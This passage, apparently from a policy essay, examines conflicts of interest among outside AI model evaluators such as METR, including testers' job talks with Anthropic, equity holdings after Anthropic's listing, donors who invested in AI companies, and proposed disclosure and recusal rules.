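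Lucca and colleagues think the pattern fits "regulatory schooling", in which people join a regulator to learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge. This is more reassuring than bribery by job offer, but staff who plan to sell their knowledge gain from keeping the rules complicated. The data also can't rule out individual favors, because a few dozen examiners could have been lenient with their future employers without changing a state's enforcement figures by much.

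### Why the results differ

The studies disagree largely because they compared different things. Cornaggia and colleagues looked at how analysts treated their future employers. deHaan and colleagues looked at how hard lawyers fought in general, comparing those who went to private firms with those who didn't. Both results could hold for the same person, who might be strict in nearly every case but lenient in the one that involves a future employer. The credit analysts fit this pattern fairly well, since they treated other companies normally.

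The employers also wanted different things. A company that issues bonds has little reason to hire an analyst who downgrades it. A firm that files patent applications wants them granted. A law firm that hires from the SEC wants lawyers who can win hard cases, and its clients have more reason to pay for a good defense when the SEC enforces the law aggressively.

The quality of the work was also easier to see in some of these jobs. An SEC lawyer faces skilled opponents, often before a judge, so a weak case tends to be exposed. When an examiner wrongly grants a patent, usually nobody reviews it unless someone sues years later.

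### How far this carries over to AI testing

No comparable study of AI testers exists, and one would be hard to do. The patent study covered over a million decisions, while the published outside assessments of frontier models are few and mostly measure different things. The credit study needed several agencies grading the same company on the same scale, and AI has no such scale. The case for worrying about AI testers therefore has to rest on how closely their situation resembles that of the people in those studies.

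An SEC lawyer can choose among hundreds of law firms, most of which have no connection to the case at hand. An AI tester who wants to work at the frontier has only a handful of possible employers, and may assess several of them within a year or two. The company under assessment is therefore nearly always a possible future employer. This closely resembles the position of patent examiners, who, like analysts, were more lenient toward possible employers. Rivalry between companies slightly weakens the incentive to be lenient, since a report that annoys Anthropic may not hurt a tester's chances at OpenAI.

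In another respect, AI companies are more like law firms. Their safety teams look for the same flaws that evaluators do, and a safety team has good reason to hire someone who has just broken its monitoring system. Benton describes former colleagues at Anthropic as terrified of what they are building, which suggests that some people on those teams would welcome a harsh report. This is probably the best argument that skill-signaling works in AI evaluation. The argument is weaker if the hiring decision belongs to someone higher up who was hoping to release the model on time.

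Embedded assessments make both incentives stronger. METR says its hiring process may include an in-person work trial. A tester who spends weeks working inside a company is in effect doing a similar trial, even if nobody intends it. The company's staff can see how the tester works, and the tester can find out what it would be like to work with them.

Publishing a report should let any potential employer see how good the tester is. But when the company under assessment redacts most of the evidence, other employers see only the conclusions, while the company's own staff still know what the tester found. The tester's reputation then depends more on that company's opinion. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic this way: METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic controlled the evidence. That makes Anthropic the potential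 employer best informed about the testers' talent.

A bigger pay gap between testers and AI company staff makes whichever incentive a tester already has harder to resist, as in the worked example. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI companies, but base salary excludes the shares that these companies also give their staff.

Some test findings are easier to check than others. In March 2026, METR's tester attacked Anthropic's monitoring system and found vulnerabilities that Anthropic's engineers could check for themselves. A tester who wanted a job at Anthropic would have had every reason to find as many as possible. An estimate of how much AI is speeding up a company's research is much harder to check. METR settled on about twice the earlier pace, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. According to Brinsa, the team was not unanimous. If a tester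 leaned slightly toward one end of such a range, it would be almost impossible to detect, even later.

A tester who gets a model to do something dangerous has a transcript to prove it, whereas a failed attempt may only mean that the tester gave up too soon. Testers who want to show a possible employer their skill therefore gain much more from finding dangers than from carefully reporting that there were none. This could bias their work in a way that doesn't look like favoritism. They might spend a week on a spectacular but unlikely attack and neglect a dull weakness that matters more.

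Based on a comparison of the fields, career incentives are probably least worrying when a tester attacks a specific safeguard and the company can reproduce the results, and most worrying when a tester has to use confidential material to make an overall judgment about a company that might hire them. Embedded assessments increasingly include such overall judgments.

### The job talks during METR's assessment of Anthropic

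The clearest known example comes from that same assessment, which METR published on November 5, 2026. In the report's section on its methods, METR disclosed that one member of the team had been in talks with Anthropic about a role. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the disclosure, saying that the team member received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

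The job talks did not appear in the report's checklist, which was based on AEF-1. Bak-Coleman points out that METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. That answer was accurate, since job talks are not employment. Readers knew about the talks only because METR disclosed more than the checklist required.

METR's general policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose in its reports any that remain. Here it did both, by assigning a reviewer and telling readers. It could also have taken the team member off the project. That would have dealt with the conflict more completely, but losing a member sets back a small team that has spent weeks learning how a company works.

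Bot Mutiny gives the team's size as the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. If the person in job talks worked on the assessment full time, they would have done about two fifths of the work. On a team of twenty, the other members could have offset the same conflict of interest much more easily.

How much protection the review gave depends on what the reviewer could check. A colleague who goes through the numbers and the drafting can catch a calculation skewed in Anthropic's favor or a sentence that is too lenient on the company. Omissions are harder to catch. The team relied on internal data and about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, and it did not try out the unreleased models itself. If an interviewer accepts a vague answer, the notes may contain nothing that looks wrong. A reviewer who had sat in on the interviews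 would have a fair chance of noticing, much better than that of a reviewer who joined at the drafting stage.

The reviewer also works for METR, which depends on companies inviting it back. A colleague's review can correct for one tester's hope of a job, but not for their shared interest in keeping companies willing to work with METR.

Turning the offer down counts in the team member's favor because, unlike the credit analysts, they did not go on to collect a salary from the company they had assessed. But it doesn't rule out a conflict of interest, since people usually decide about an offer at the end of a negotiation, and the incentive to please exists during the talks. The conflict was real if the team member still wanted the job when the important judgments were made, whatever they decided afterward, and close to nothing if they had already lost interest.

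It isn't obvious which answer would have pleased Anthropic. A finding that AI was greatly speeding up its research would strengthen the case for restrictions on the company. Bak-Coleman, however, calls METR's assessment the "pre-IPO assessment", because it came shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its models were improving at twice the old rate. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who is responsible for its safety policy on scaling up models, wrote afterward that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement would be expected whether METR had got it right or had been too friendly. Not knowing which answer the company would prefer makes it harder for a tester to please it, but also harder for a reviewer to detect bias.

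No published evidence suggests that the job talks changed anything in the report. METR also handled them better than the law firms and rating agencies in the older studies had to, since researchers there had to infer people's ambitions from their later careers. A study that used this method on METR's staff would count this person among those who stayed and miss the talks with Anthropic. Some of the credit analysts and patent examiners who stayed must also have hoped for an offer that never came or turned one down. If they too were lenient with the firms they were talking to, comparing those who left with those who stayed would understate how much the prospect of a job affects judgment.

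## Shares and other personal financial interests of testers

A tester who used to work at an AI company may still own shares in it worth more than ten years of the tester's salary. Shares can bias a tester in much the same way as the hope of a job there, but their value is easier to calculate. The tester can also get rid of them, though not always quickly.

### How staff come to own shares

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity (part-ownership of the company). This usually takes the form of stock options, which let employees buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, or restricted stock units, which turn into shares once the employee has stayed long enough. Equity vests, or becomes the employee's to keep, in installments, and people who leave early normally lose whatever hasn't vested. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any stock vests, according to Axios. Coxon left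 after four months, but still had equity in OpenAI.

Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell. No stock exchange lists them, and the company usually controls who may buy them. In May 2026, when Anthropic was still private, The Next Web wrote that the company had to comply with securities rules and keep track of its owners, but also needed to give staff some way to sell, because equity helps to attract and keep them. Private companies often deal with this by holding periodic share sales, in which investors buy from staff at a set price. Someone who leaves between sales has to wait for the next one, and can sell then only if the company lets former staff take part.

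Unsold shares give a company some power over former employees who hold them. Until 2024, OpenAI had exit agreements that put departing employees' vested equity at risk if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped those agreements after a public outcry. A tester with unsold shares in a private company might reasonably be nervous about annoying it, even if nobody there has made a threat.

The value of the shares can also change a lot during the wait. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. Ignoring the effect of newly issued shares, a stake worth $2 million in February was worth about $5 million in May, whether or not its owner wanted that much invested in one company.

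Former staff of Google DeepMind and Meta rarely have this problem, because Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded and people who leave can usually sell their vested shares soon afterward.

### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic's shares started trading on the Nasdaq on November 18, 2026. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined equity of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each, but the typical holding is likely much smaller because early employees probably own far more than recent ones.

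Insiders usually agree to a lock-up, which bars them from selling their shares for some months after a listing so that heavy selling doesn't push the price down. Securities rules can also impose a wait. In a model prospectus from the law firm Cooley, holders of some shares issued to staff have to wait 90 days to sell them under the relevant rule.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that Anthropic's directors and officers other than the founders, along with current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 10% of the group's locked-up holdings from the first trading day. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists the next release dates as December 15, January 5, January 19 and February 2. A larger release follows Anthropic's results for 2026, with others over the next year.

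The listing gradually removes the best reason for former employees who now test models to still own shares. If company A in the hypothetical case had listed on Anthropic's terms, and the 10% cap applied equally to every holder, researcher R could have sold $500,000 of the $5 million stake on the first day. Selling the rest might have taken up to a year.

Lock-up dates could also affect when a tester publishes. If R plans to sell shares in February, a harsh report would cost R money if it came out in January but not if it came out in March. R could delay the report by asking for another round of checks, without softening any findings. A fixed publication schedule, like the quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues recommend, would make such delays harder.

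Testers who work inside a listed company also face a legal problem. US law generally forbids people with a duty of confidentiality from trading on important information that isn't public, and someone who works in Anthropic's offices is likely to learn some. A tester who owns shares when an assessment starts may therefore be unable to sell them until it ends. An evaluator that wants its testers to sell has to require this before the assessment starts. The same law should stop a tester from betting against the shares before publishing bad news, which is much easier with a listed company than with a private one.

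### What researcher R stands to lose

The table compares R's $100,000 loss from a 2% fall in company A's share price with the loss on other holdings. It assumes a tester earns $250,000 a year and the index fund, which owns a small piece of every large listed company, has 2% of its money in A.

| Holding | Amount invested in A | Loss if A falls 2% | Share of a year's salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| R's shares | $5 million | $100,000 | 40% |
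| R's shares after selling 10% | $4.5 million | $90,000 | 36% |
| A stake equal to the reported Anthropic average | $44 million | $880,000 | 352% |
| $500,000 in an index fund | $10,000 | $200 | 0.08% |

R would lose nearly five months' pay, 500 times as much as the index fund holder. Very few people would change a safety finding to save $200, but some might to save $100,000, and many more might give the company the benefit of the doubt without realizing why.

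However, the price might not fall. At its closing price on November 20, Anthropic was worth about $1.18 trillion, so a 2% drop would erase nearly $24 billion, which is a lot for a single report to cause. If R thinks there is only a one in ten chance of such a drop, the expected loss is $10,000, or about two weeks' pay. Share prices also move for many other reasons. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $88.30 two days later, a fall of 21%. A tester could easily conclude that a report hardly matters compared with swings that large.

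It is also hard to know which findings would lower a developer's share price. Investors might like evidence that a model can do something dangerous, because it is also evidence that the model is very capable. A report that the company's safeguards had failed would be harder to see as good news.

A shareholder who plans to keep the shares for years might gain from finding a flaw. Suppose the flaw could lead to an incident that cuts the share price by 30% and costs R $1.5 million. If reporting the flaw makes that incident 10 percentage points less likely, the report saves R an expected $150,000, more than the $100,000 it costs. But R would gain more by telling the company privately and keeping the flaw out of the public report. Shares may therefore bias what testers publish more than what they look for.

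A fall in the share price can cause a much larger percentage loss on stock options than on shares. An option to buy at $75 is worth $13.30 if exercised when the share price is $88.30. A 2% fall in the share price cuts that value by $1.77, or 13%. If R's $5 million were all in options like these, R would lose about $660,000 instead of $100,000, leaving aside the chance that the price recovers before the options expire.

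### Funds, spouses, pledges and rivals

The simplest case is a tester who directly owns equity in the company they assess. This gives the tester a reason to be lenient, which gets stronger as the equity makes up more of their wealth.

Indirect equity usually creates a weak bias in the same direction, since most people who save for retirement own small stakes in many large companies. The direction is less clear when a tester owns shares in another company that has invested in the assessed one. Alphabet, for example, has invested in Anthropic and also competes with it, so a former Google DeepMind employee with Alphabet shares could gain or lose from a harsh report on Anthropic, and probably couldn't predict which.

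A spouse's shares affect the household's wealth as much as the tester's own would, but the tester can't decide to sell them. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported that Holden Karnofsky had joined Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife. Earlier, while advising on safety standards for AI companies, he had publicly disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Karnofsky was not a tester, but his case shows that a marriage can give someone a financial interest in two competing developers. A rule that covers only shares in the tester's own name would miss interests held through a spouse.

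Shares pledged to charity are harder to judge as a financial interest. If the pledge is legally binding, the owner can't get the money back, so a fall in the price costs the charity instead. But someone who gives away millions presumably cares a lot about the cause, and so still wants the price to rise. Anthropic also adds to its employees' gifts. By one employee's public account, early staff could get a three-for-one match on up to half of their equity. *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) describes the cost to shareholders, which Anthropic reported to prospective investors as a non-cash expense.

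If R had pledged half of the $5 million on those terms and the company had matched the gift in shares, the charity would be due $10 million in stock. A 2% fall in the share price would then cost R $50,000 and the charity $200,000. The pledge would have halved R's personal loss but more than doubled the total that depended on the share price. If R cared about the charity's work as much as their own money, the pledge would give R a stronger reason to be lenient.

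Shares in a rival might make a tester too harsh. If Coxon, who holds OpenAI equity, assessed an Anthropic model, a damaging report could send some customers to OpenAI. The effect on his shares would probably be small. Suppose a report took $24 billion off the assessed company's value and a tenth of that went to a rival of equal size. The rival's shares would rise by 0.2%, and someone with a $5 million stake in it would gain $10,000. A report could also lower the rival's shares if it made people think that all frontier models were dangerous, because governments might then restrict every company. That would give the tester a reason to describe an industry-wide problem as specific to one company.

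### The proposed rules

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal, as part of a plan for how outside audits of AI companies should work. Its general principle is that individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in a company they assess. A footnote relaxes this because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies, and excluding them all could leave too few qualified people. The lead auditor could own no direct equity in the audited company and would have to disclose any indirect conflicts. Everyone else on the audit could keep their shares but would have to disclose them.

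Under this proposal, R could not lead an assessment of company A but could work on one after disclosing the $5 million. This leaves a loophole, because a lead auditor with no shares could sign off on work that R actually did. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a lead will serve as a front for a subcontractor. They answer that this could happen under any conflict-of-interest rule, and suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. Signing gives the lead a reason to check the work, but it may not help much if only R understands A's systems.

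Brundage and colleagues note that auditors can own part of an AI company indirectly, through an index fund or another company's shares, and suggest adapting existing rules on auditors' investments instead of inventing new ones. They also point out that former employees of private companies can't easily sell their shares at short notice. They don't say how large an indirect stake must be to count, or what should happen to a lead auditor who wants to sell but can't.

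The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of the people who would have to follow these rules helped write about them. They know how small the pool of experts is, but they also have an interest in a rule that their colleagues can meet. Not every contributor endorses every claim.

Anthropic's criterion that evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess is stricter if it applies to individuals, because it covers lead and junior testers alike and disclosure would not satisfy it. It would not cover shares in a rival, which is one reason to combine a ban with disclosure. The standard may also be easier for Anthropic to set than for evaluators to meet, since evaluators have to find staff who qualify.

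Anthropic applies similar thinking to its own governance. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which generally has the power to elect a majority of the company's board, is meant to consist of "financially disinterested trustees".

### Whether people who judge safety should accept equity

AI company employees and their critics have argued publicly about equity, mostly about the equity that safety staff inside the companies receive as part of their pay. The critics think that someone who may have to say a model is too dangerous to train further or release shouldn't lose a fortune by saying so. The evidence about AI risk is usually ambiguous, which makes it easy for honest people to convince themselves of the answer that suits them.

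Some employees reply that they never think about their shares when they argue for something that would cost the company money. They may be right, but this is weak evidence because people often don't notice what influences them.

A better argument against asking safety staff to refuse equity is that it would shrink the pool of candidates. Equity is a large part of pay at AI companies. If only safety staff gave it up, they would earn far less than colleagues who make models more capable, and a good researcher who cares about both safety and money might choose to do that work instead. A company could avoid this by paying safety staff the same total in cash. That would remove the link to the share price, though they would still depend on the company for their salaries.

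This reply is much less convincing for outside testers. Evaluators don't pay their staff in AI company shares, so a tester only has to sell shares from an earlier job and can keep the proceeds. The tester would owe tax and miss any later rise in the price, but would give up much less than Coxon did by leaving before his equity vested. The pool shrinks mainly because some people can't sell yet, which should become less common among former Anthropic staff as the lock-ups end.

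People who defend keeping equity also argue that getting rid of it solves only part of the problem, since R, for example, would still have the housemate and the job approach. One Anthropic employee argued that friends and colleagues distort judgment far more than shares do, and that the decision to live in Berkeley or San Francisco probably matters about ten times as much. The employee added that colleagues with much larger holdings would donate to the same causes anyway, so a person who gave up their shares would want Anthropic to succeed almost as much as before. These are plausible guesses, but nobody has measured the effects. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that testers should keep their shares, because selling them takes a few minutes once the lock-up ends, while changing one's friends and beliefs is much harder and may not be desirable.

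Money can also make people more independent. Someone with $5 million in the bank can afford to offend every AI company and never work for one again, so the prospect of a job should matter less to them. But this argument favors testers who were paid in shares and have since sold them. If a tester's $5 million is still in company A's stock, most of that independence depends on A.

Some people think shareholders' warnings are more believable because they go against the shareholders' financial interests. This argument probably works best inside a company, where an employee can tell colleagues that a delay will cost everyone in the room money. But the public often suspects that warnings about dangerous AI are a way to advertise powerful AI. Coxon could answer that suspicion because he had given up his Anthropic equity. A tester who writes for the public is therefore usually more credible without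 shares, whichever way the shares would have biased the report.

### What is known about testers' holdings

Very little is known about which testers own shares in AI developers, or how many. Brundage and colleagues write that many frontier AI experts have equity in these companies, but they give no figures. They recommend public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, but no such register appears to exist for AI testers. Government testers face legal limits on what they may own, but these limits do not make their holdings public.

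Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* commits it to recusing anyone with a financial interest in the organization under evaluation, and METR promises to disclose conflicts that it could not mitigate. If a METR report does not mention shares, nobody on the team may have owned any, or METR may have reassigned someone who did, and readers can't tell which.

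Anyone who worked at Anthropic for more than six months before joining an evaluator probably left with some vested equity, unless they had turned it down. They may since have sold it, given it away or kept it. The listing gave them a chance to sell, but as MarketWatch points out, outsiders cannot yet tell how many of the 315 million shares eligible for sale on the first day were sold.

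## Donors and investors who back both AI companies and evaluators

A tester who owns no shares in an AI company may still be paid by someone who does. Several large donors to AI safety were early investors in Anthropic, and they or their foundations have also funded outside evaluators. Investment announcements, grant databases and tax filings show some of these overlaps, but these records are far from complete.

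### Who has backed both

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, donate through the foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is legally separate but advises on where much of that money goes. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's first major funding round in May 2021 (MergerLinks, 2021) and later served as a nonvoting observer on its board. In early 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit. Their spokesman would not tell the New York Times which one, according to the article quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

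The size of the stake is also uncertain. *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* (Wise, 2026) reports that Forbes valued the stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later put it at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic. At the closing price on November 20, 2026, 0.8% would be worth about $9 billion. Moskovitz has said that the shares are "entirely in our foundation", which suggests that Good Ventures holds them. But the foundation's latest available tax filing, which reports $10.1 billion in assets, groups private investments under generic labels and doesn't mention Anthropic. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has written that the shares did not go to his organization.

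Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, which raised $124 million. The EA Forum's entry on Anthropic also lists him as an investor in the next round. The announcements don't give the size of his stake, but *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names him among the early investors who could profit from the company's listing.

Tallinn funds evaluators through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a panel of recommenders estimates how useful each extra dollar would be to each applicant. Tallinn decides how much to defer to each recommender, software combines the numbers, and he can adjust the result. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* says that twelve people served as recommenders in 2025. Three of them chose to stay anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether those three had ties to the applicants.

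The table lists grants to organizations that test models or assess companies' safety practices. Open Philanthropy's pages *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* and *Apollo Research — General Support* record the two Apollo grants, and its grant list includes the small one to SecureBio. A matching pledge is money the recipient gets only if other people donate too.

| Funder | Recipient | Date | Amount | Of which matching pledge |
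|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Alignment Research Center | 2022 | $1,515,000 | none |
| Open Philanthropy | Apollo Research | June 2023 | $1,535,480 | none |
| Open Philanthropy | Apollo Research | after June 2023 | $2,178,700 | none |
| Open Philanthropy | SecureBio | not given | $37,000 | none |
| Tallinn | METR | 2025 | $548,000 | $428,000 |
| Tallinn | SecureBio | 2025 | $754,000 | none |
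| Tallinn | FAR.AI | 2025 | $919,000 | $719,000 |
| Tallinn | Palisade Research | 2025 | $1,133,000 | $928,000 |
| Tallinn | SaferAI | 2025 | $311,000 | $111,000 |

Tallinn's five grants total about $3.7 million, out of $34.3 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that year. Matching pledges make up 60% of the $3.7 million. Recipients have to find other donors to collect the pledged money, which probably makes them somewhat less dependent on Tallinn. The fund gives this as one of the purposes of the pledges. Tallinn is also funding the 2026 round, in which the fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million.

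Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, invested in the same 2021 round, and Schmidt Sciences, which he and his wife founded, is one of METR's donors. METR also thanks Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker, for support from funds that pool money from many donors, but doesn't give an amount. Outsiders can't tell how many of those donors own AI shares.

Some evaluators receive funding with closer ties to AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models, lists grants to Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

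### METR's donors and its rules on donations

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organization. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reported about $38 million for Canary, METR's joint project with the research organization RAND, including about $17 million for METR. In August 2026 METR announced $71 million in new commitments over the previous six months.

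METR's current list of donors also includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the Sijbrandij Foundation, several individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Dylan Field, a co-founder of the design software company Figma. Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving are not named, but the list ends with "many others". It does not include the amounts given.

METR refuses money from AI companies and also bars donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Its earlier rule was less strict. In a fundraising post on the EA Forum that appears to date from 2025, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. A company's engineers could therefore, in principle, have provided almost half the funding of the organization assessing their work.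 Barnes explained that METR had to compete for staff with the companies, where pay was rising very fast.

The new rule covers employees but not investors. It bars an Anthropic engineer from giving METR even $100 but allows a $548,000 donation from the man who led Anthropic's first major funding round. This distinction has some logic, because an employee may have worked on the system being assessed, and a company could use its staff to pass money along. But an early investor usually has far more money at stake than a typical engineer. The rule also doesn't mention former employees who still hold shares, and it is unclear whether it would stop an employee from giving to a pooled fund that later independently chose to fund METR.

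Several companies also let METR use their models for free for general research, not just for particular evaluations. Gyges objects that this access is worth cash, since it is the main product the companies sell, and he is right that it counts as support. But the roughly $400,000 of free use in the Hugging Face investigation is less than 1% of METR's new commitments, so METR could probably have paid for it, though it can't simply buy access to unreleased models.

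### The capture argument, link by link

Critics worry about donors who fund evaluators and whose wealth rises with an AI company's value. They argue that the evaluators, afraid of displeasing the donor, soften their findings about the company. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures".

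Kevin Bass (2026), a Substack author, published the boldest version of the argument on X on September 14, two days after Amodei proposed embedding evaluators. He claimed that METR depends on the growth of more than $7 billion in Anthropic stock, which he said makes up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. He also described Good Ventures as the dominant funder of the whole network around METR. He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation. The post had nearly 5 million views when Wise reported on it the next day without verifying its claims.

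Moskovitz and his wife no longer own the Anthropic shares, so a higher price doesn't make them richer. But like employees who have pledged shares to charity, they may still want the price to rise. If the nonprofit still holds 0.8% of Anthropic, a 2% fall in the share price would reduce the value of its stake by about $190 million, well over twice METR's new commitments. It would help if the couple named the nonprofit, because people could then check whether it funds evaluators.

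Apollo Research clearly has a funding link to Open Philanthropy, which provided its startup money. METR's link is much weaker than Bass suggests. Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center while METR was still part of it, and Gyges thinks METR has since mostly cut that tie. He points to one remaining link, the $10 million METR recently received from a RAND program that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone understood the money would end up at METR, but he admits he can't prove it.

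This calculation assumes that he is right, that Good Ventures holds the Anthropic shares, and that it is the source of the RAND money. If the foundation's $10.1 billion in assets included the shares at Forbes' estimate of $500 million, revaluing them at Bass's figure of $7.7 billion would raise the total to $17.3 billion, and Anthropic would be about 45% of the portfolio. Anthropic would be a majority only if the foundation had valued the shares at more than $2.4 billion in its tax filing. That is possible, because nobody outside knows what value it used.

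On the same figures, Good Ventures would still have $9.6 billion if Anthropic's shares became worthless, so it would not "go under", which is what Bass predicts for many of METR's funders. If it cut its grants in proportion, METR's $10 million would shrink by about $4.5 million, or 6% of the $71 million. METR might lose more than that because some of its other donors also own AI shares. Still, calling this dependence on Anthropic's stock is a big exaggeration, and calling it "payroll" is wrong.

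How much an evaluator fears displeasing a donor should depend on how easily it could replace the money. Tallinn's 2025 grant equals less than 1% of METR's new commitments, and the RAND money about 14%, so METR could survive losing either. A new organization with one main funder is in a much weaker position, as Apollo Research may have been in 2023. Having many donors helps less if they all own shares in the same company. Tallinn and Schmidt both invested in Anthropic, so METR's donors are a bit less diverse than they look, although most have no obvious tie to the company.

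Most of the evidence suggests that the donors do not want gentle findings, which the chain also requires. Moskovitz told the New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* describes Tallinn as ambivalent about Anthropic from the start, because he thought another competitor might speed up AI development. A closer oil-industry comparison would be an early Shell investor who gave his shares to charity, campaigned for less drilling and then paid for pollution inspectors. People would still want to know about the shares, but few would expect him to punish an inspector for finding a leak. Donors' public statements may not reflect what they want, but they are part of the evidence an evaluator has when guessing what would displease a donor.

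Bass argues that alarming reports also serve Anthropic, because alarm about AI makes its models look powerful and brings in more money for regulation. But his theory then fits any result. He could say METR was protecting the stock if it reported that Anthropic's safeguards worked, or feeding the alarm if it reported that they had failed.

There is no published evidence that a donor's stake changed a finding, but hardly anyone has looked. As far as the public record shows, the largest overlaps between METR's donors and AI investors involve Anthropic. If donors' shares influence METR's work, a testable prediction is that it will treat Anthropic more leniently than OpenAI when the evidence against the two is equally strong. Testing this would require several assessments of both companies on similar terms, and redactions make such assessments hard to compare.

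Publishing early drafts could also help readers see whether a review was softened. In May 2026, METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of its review of part of Anthropic's risk report, each with an appendix on how the two differed. Anyone can check whether the second version is milder than the first, but the comparison can't reveal softening that happened before the first version.

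Donors can also influence testing by choosing whom to fund. A donor who thinks the main danger is losing control of AI will fund people who study that danger. Even if those people report exactly what they find and never think about the donor's shares, after ten years the field might have learned a lot about rogue agents and much less about, say, fraud or discrimination. The usual replies about charitable vehicles or diversified funding don't address this, because donors who share the outlook of effective altruism may fund similar work even if they own no AI shares.

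### When one company owns part of another's evaluator

Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside neural networks. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million Series A round in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its shares, it partly owns a company that is due to examine OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

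This differs from the donor cases because the worry is that the evaluator may be too harsh on its investor's rival. A damaging report on OpenAI could help Anthropic, and Goodfire might want to please an investor whose money or business it may need again. A Goodfire manager might care a great deal about whether Anthropic joins the next funding round. Anthropic's return on the shares hardly matters, because even if it had supplied the entire $50 million, that would be about 0.004% of its own value in late November.

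OpenAI also has to think about secrecy, because investors in startups often get regular reports on the business and some get a board seat. Anthropic shouldn't learn anything about OpenAI's unreleased models this way if Goodfire keeps client work confidential, but outsiders can't see the contracts. Bak-Coleman, who drew attention to the case, notes that it is unclear from the announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The investment was public, so OpenAI presumably knew about it when it chose Goodfire, which is some evidence that it considered the risk manageable. OpenAI is also well placed to object if a report is unfair to it.

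Bak-Coleman contrasts this with two American heart associations that write treatment guidelines together. They treat a panelist's tie to a competing manufacturer as relevant, and let that panelist discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. Similarly, Goodfire could do the technical work while another evaluator made the overall judgment about OpenAI's safety. This would keep Goodfire's unusual skills available, but the other evaluator would have to rely on Goodfire's account of what it found.

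### People who have worked for the funders

Holden Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president, co-founded and ran Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic. An older version of METR's *Holden Karnofsky* page shows that he advised METR without pay while he was Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy. The current version lists him as a former adviser who is no longer affiliated with METR. Anyone at METR who disagreed with his advice at the time would have been disagreeing with a senior figure at the field's largest funder.

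Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic in late 2025. The move gave Anthropic an employee who knows how the funder thinks, and gave the funder's staff a former colleague at a company that their grantees assess. It has little direct bearing on any test, because Carlsmith was not a tester.

Ajeya Cotra moved from funding AI safety research at Open Philanthropy to METR's technical staff, and Gyges writes that several other prominent METR employees used to hold prominent roles at the funder. A former grantmaker knows what funders like to read and may hope to work for one again. Cotra's best-known assessment, the Hugging Face investigation, concerned OpenAI. Moskovitz's known stake is in Anthropic, so if a wish to protect it had any effect, it would have been a reason to be harder on OpenAI.

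Page Hedley of Guidelight used to advise OpenAI and ran the AI program at Longview. When Anthropic was starting out, Tallinn declined a seat on its board and argued for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy to join instead. People at the funders were therefore close to Anthropic well before anyone proposed that evaluators work in its offices.

### The funders' own conflict rules

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* states that many of its staff have close personal ties to organizations that benefit from its grants. Everyone who investigates grants must keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and financial interests that might cause a conflict, and update it at least once a year. The legal team can recommend telling the other approvers about a conflict, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the person off the grant. Staff can't trade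 shares on a restricted list, and the policy discourages them from joining grantees' boards. An earlier version from Open Philanthropy gave the example of an employee whose spouse is an executive at a grantee.

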